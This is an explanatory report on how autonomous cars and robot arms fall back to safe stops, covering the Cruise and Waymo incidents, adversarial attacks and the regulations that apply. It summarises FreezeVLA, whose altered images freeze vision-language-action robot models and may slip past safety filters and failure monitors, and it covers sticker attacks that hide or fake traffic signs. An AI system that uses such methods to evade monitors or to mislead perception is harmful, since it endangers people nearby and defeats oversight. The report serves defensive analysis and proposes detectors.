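A fallback in driving usually aims to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane or pulling over to the shoulder.

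Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that "minimal risk" need not mean the risk is minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard. Some regulators have also moved towards a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of a new UN regulation.

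Industrial robots have a protective stop, which halts them in an orderly way to protect people and saves the program's state so that work can resume. A safety sensor can trigger it automatically, for example when someone walks into the robot's workspace. An emergency stop is meant for a person to trigger.

Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once and leaves mechanical brakes to hold the arm.
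- A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest under control, then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the arm to rest and keeps the power on, so the motors can hold its position.

The choice matters when the robot is carrying something. An electromagnetic gripper drops a steel plate if the stop also cuts power to the gripper. A gripper that keeps its power can still lose its load if the stop is too abrupt. When an arm lowering an object of mass m decelerates at a, the gripper must supply a force of m(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A gripper that can hold at most 1.5 times the object's weight will therefore drop it if the arm decelerates faster than about 4.9 metres per second squared. If the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, a slower stop that lets it set the pan on the bench may be safer than any immediate stop.

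The main danger when a car stops on a fast road is being hit from behind. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second needs more than 100 metres to react and stop. Pulling over reduces that danger, but the car has to steer for several more seconds using a perception system that may be under attack.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. It was not an attack. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first, throwing her into the robotaxi's path.

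Koopman reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later. After only a twentieth of a second, it began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres per hour. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, confirms the distance.

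Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly registered a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Carrier Management (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car also failed to detect where the pedestrian was and was wrong about its own location.

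The car chose its fallback using perception that had already failed, although one of its cameras had a view of the pedestrian's legs throughout. An attacker's patch that corrupts perception could likewise lead a car to choose the wrong response. A measurement that did not depend on recognising a person limited the harm. The pedestrian's body made one wheel spin, and the car's software detected that the vehicle was not moving as commanded. The car then slowed to a stop, 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

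Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing could easily miss a fault that rare, so engineers need to test fallbacks in simulation, including with false sensor data.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. He suggests that a designer might have avoided this because robotaxis that blocked streets had attracted intense criticism, which gave companies a reason to clear the road quickly. His evidence comes mainly from partly redacted reports that Cruise commissioned, and he warns that they may present the company favourably.

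### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Stationary robotaxis caused the opposite problem two years later, again without anyone attacking the cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the safest choice. On the day of a power outage in San Francisco, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they made so many requests that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A witness quoted by Fortune (2025) counted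 five at one junction.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. Mission Local (2025) reported that they were back on the road on Sunday afternoon. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and frozen robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake or a fire.

Remote help works well when cars need it at different times. As an invented example, suppose ten operators each handle two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator. Waymo does not give the actual number of requests or how long the cars waited.

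An attack detector could cause a similar backlog even without an attacker. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so low sun or an unfamiliar kind of road sign might trigger false alarms in many of them at once. An attacker could also try to cause a backlog by placing patches at several busy junctions.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information comes from outside the car's own sensors and should reduce the number of requests for help. An operator could use fleet data in a similar way against attacks. Repeated alarms from different cars at one junction suggest that something there needs inspection, while simultaneous alarms across a city suggest a shared fault. But if the cars ask for help less often, people will see fewer of the scenes that confuse the cars, some of which might be attacks.

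### Attacks that aim for the stop

In San Francisco in 2023, activists protesting against the spread of robotaxis stopped Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The activists needed no knowledge of the software.

A car with an unknown object on its bonnet probably should stop, because the object may block a sensor or fall into the road. Stopping worked as containment but blocked a lane, which a better detector would not have prevented. An operator can reduce this disruption mainly by getting a person to the car quickly.

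*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible way to stop a robot arm. The researchers altered camera images so that a VLA would output its signal for ending a sequence of actions or doing nothing. The robot then stays still despite its instruction. They optimised each image against 20 instructions, including rewordings chosen because they made the model harder to freeze, and then tested it with an instruction outside that set.

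The table gives the share of altered images that froze the model, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The middle columns show results for simpler versions of the attack.

| Model | Random noise | Optimised on one instruction | Optimised on 20 instructions | *FreezeVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

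Most of the gain comes from using many instructions. Searching for resistant wordings adds only two to three percentage points on SpatialVLA and OpenVLA, but about 11 on π0.

These were digital changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 to each colour value, spread over the whole image, and the attacker had full access to the model. *FreezeVLA* does not include a printed patch or a real robot, so it shows that the models have this weakness but not that someone could exploit it in a physical attack. It gives a reasonable argument that the effect would last, because a frozen arm keeps its camera's view the same, while an attack that moves the arm changes that view and may weaken itself. In a real room, changing light and people walking past would still alter the image.

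Freezing also gets past the safety filters that limit commands, because an arm that commands no movement never breaks a speed or distance rule. *FreezeVLA* claims that the attack can evade failure monitors too, since a frozen robot looks like one that has finished or is waiting, but the paper's experiments do not test this. *SAFE*, one of the monitors it cites, might well detect the attack because its training examples include arms that freeze.

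Another defence would be a simple timer that calls a person if the robot's joints have not moved for ten seconds and its task is unfinished. Joint readings are enough to show that the arm is still, but checking whether the task is finished is harder because it usually requires a camera. To avoid relying on the attacked model for that check, the robot could ask a person to confirm completion, at least for tasks where an unnoticed delay is dangerous.

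### How commercial cars respond to altered traffic signs

Tests on production cars offer some evidence of how these attacks perform outside the laboratory. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove the cars on the roof of a car park towards stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs with stickers from three published attacks, which aim to hide a sign from the camera. Car makers keep their detection models private, so the researchers computed the stickers using publicly available detectors.

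Not every car recognised both types of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The researchers tried each one three times. Two combinations worked every time, both hiding a stop sign from the same car. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it was needed. The study measured this driver-assistance display, not braking or steering. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts all sales by five brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four brands.

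Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars store a sign's location. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for less than three seconds.

Remembering signs affects attacks in opposite ways. To hide a sign, an attacker has to succeed throughout the car's approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to remember it. To fake a sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the approach contains m periods in which the car could memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, the chances of success are

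$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-x)^m,\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. With x at 50% and m at 5, attempts to hide a sign succeed 3% of the time and attempts to fake one succeed 97%.

The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to stop-sign attacks that they had printed and tested outdoors against academic models. The table shows the average success rates for hiding the sign, before and after allowing for memory.

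| Attack | Full access to the model: per frame → with memory | Transferred to six other models: per frame → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP<sub>2</sub> | 56.8% → 6.6% | 42.6% → 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% → 45.1% | 38.9% → 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% → 5.2% | 35.7% → 11.0% |

SIB also has a version that fakes a stop sign. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 87.6% with full access and 64.2% on the other models. A defence that appears to work against hidden signs may therefore make fake ones more dangerous, because if a car brakes automatically for signs it remembers, a fake that is convincing for a second could stop it.

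Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the commercial cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that the attacks did mislead had memory. Each maker's recognition model probably matters at least as much.

The slow test speed may also have helped the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour), which gives a car much more time to detect and memorise a sign. If a sign is detectable for 30 metres, a car needs one second to memorise it, and x is 90%, the formula gives a 24% chance of hiding the sign at 5 miles per hour and a 79% chance at 30 miles per hour. The formula treats each period as independent, but periods with the same sticker and the same car probably aren't, so the real difference may be smaller. Tests at normal road speeds would be more informative.

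### What companies disclose about monitoring

The three cars' memory for signs, a feature in service, can weaken an attack, but it does not detect attacks or warn the driver that someone may have altered a sign.

The safety mechanisms described after the Cruise and Waymo events are also general. Cruise's software monitored for collisions and for wheels that did not move as commanded. A physical attack could trigger those checks, but probably only after the car had hit something or lost control. Waymo's cars request confirmation in some unusual situations, which might catch an attack that lowers the system's confidence but not one that causes a high-confidence error.

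Such mechanisms do not count as monitors for physical attacks. A camera self-test can detect a dirty lens or a lost connection, but not an adversarial patch, because a working camera captures the patch in a sharp, valid image. To support a claim of attack monitoring, a company would need to state which attacks its system is designed to detect, how it tested the system with real objects, and what the vehicle or robot does after an alarm.

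Cruise's recall report and Waymo's account do not describe monitoring of this kind, but they concern events that were not attacks and are poor evidence about the rest of either company's systems. A company may also leave a detector out of its public safety documents to make it harder for attackers to adapt to it. That secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector works, and the number of such monitors in service remains uncertain for robotaxis, private cars and robots.

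### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring runtime detection. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err, which would include an adversarial patch.

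But "where appropriate" leaves providers some choice, and a provider might argue that a hardened model or a second sensor is sufficient. The article does not set a detection rate, a maximum false-alarm rate or a test with physical objects. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are among the last to take effect. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU type-approval law, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when writing new rules under that law. Whether Article 15 covers a robot depends on the robot's use and on which product laws apply.

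UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a management system for cyber risks, to equip their vehicles with measures that detect and prevent cyber-attacks, and to test that their security measures work. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and it is debatable whether a sticker on a road sign is such a threat. A manufacturer could include physical attacks in its risk assessment, but the regulation does not prescribe a test for them.

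UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver must be ready to take over. The system must check itself for failures and recognise conditions that reduce the range of its sensors. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. For protection against attacks, the regulation relies on the cybersecurity rules in Regulation 155.

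A newer framework covers vehicles with no driver to take over. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first set of global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It consists of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation is number 185, according to amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

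Manufacturers must have a safety management system and show that their vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They show this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley contrasts this with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must meet.

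A safety case could treat altered signs and printed patches as hazards, and an assessor could then ask for evidence that the vehicle handles them. That would be a better basis for testing than a general duty to resist cyber-attacks, but it would not make runtime detection compulsory. A manufacturer could argue that a second sensor contains the attack, or that such attacks are too rare to make the risk unreasonable. The second argument needs particular scrutiny because past frequency is a poor guide to what attackers will do once a method is known.

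The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It includes requirements for protective stops and for the reliability of the safety functions that trigger them. The revision added cybersecurity requirements where a security problem could affect safety, but these deal mainly with unauthorised access to the robot's controls, which a patch attacker does not need. The standard's requirements make it likely that a protective stop will work once triggered, but they do not include a test with adversarial patches or a detector that would trigger the stop when a patch comes into view.
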